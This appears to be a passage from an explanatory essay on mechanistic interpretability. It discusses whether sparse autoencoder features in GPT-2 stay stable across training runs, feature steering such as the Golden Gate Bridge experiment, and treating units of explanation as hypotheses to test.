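The plane that contains both directions has the same score in either case, but the individual features' scores differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this pattern in GPT-2. Unstable features rarely reappeared individually in other SAEs, but the subspace they spanned was nearly the same in each. However, these subspaces have an effective size of around 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, which makes them a poor substitute for readable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

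One reply is that a set of features can be useful without being the only possible set. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The feature controls the behaviour whether or not another SAE would have found it. Unstable features also tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They also built a new SAE from stable features found in several runs, and after brief training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

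This reply works for someone who wants to predict or change behaviour, because an experiment can test whether a feature serves that purpose. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model itself computes with that feature. A readable description doesn't establish that claim either, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also produce features whose descriptions score highly. Few of those features reappeared when the SAE was retrained, a problem the description scores did not reveal.

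In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against other levels of description. An explanation may hold at a higher level even when the individual units change. For SAE features, one test is to repeat an attribution with a second dictionary and see whether groups of related features keep their scores. Claims about neurons need the same caution when they extend beyond one trained model. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits can carry out much the same algorithm at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, even when their components change.
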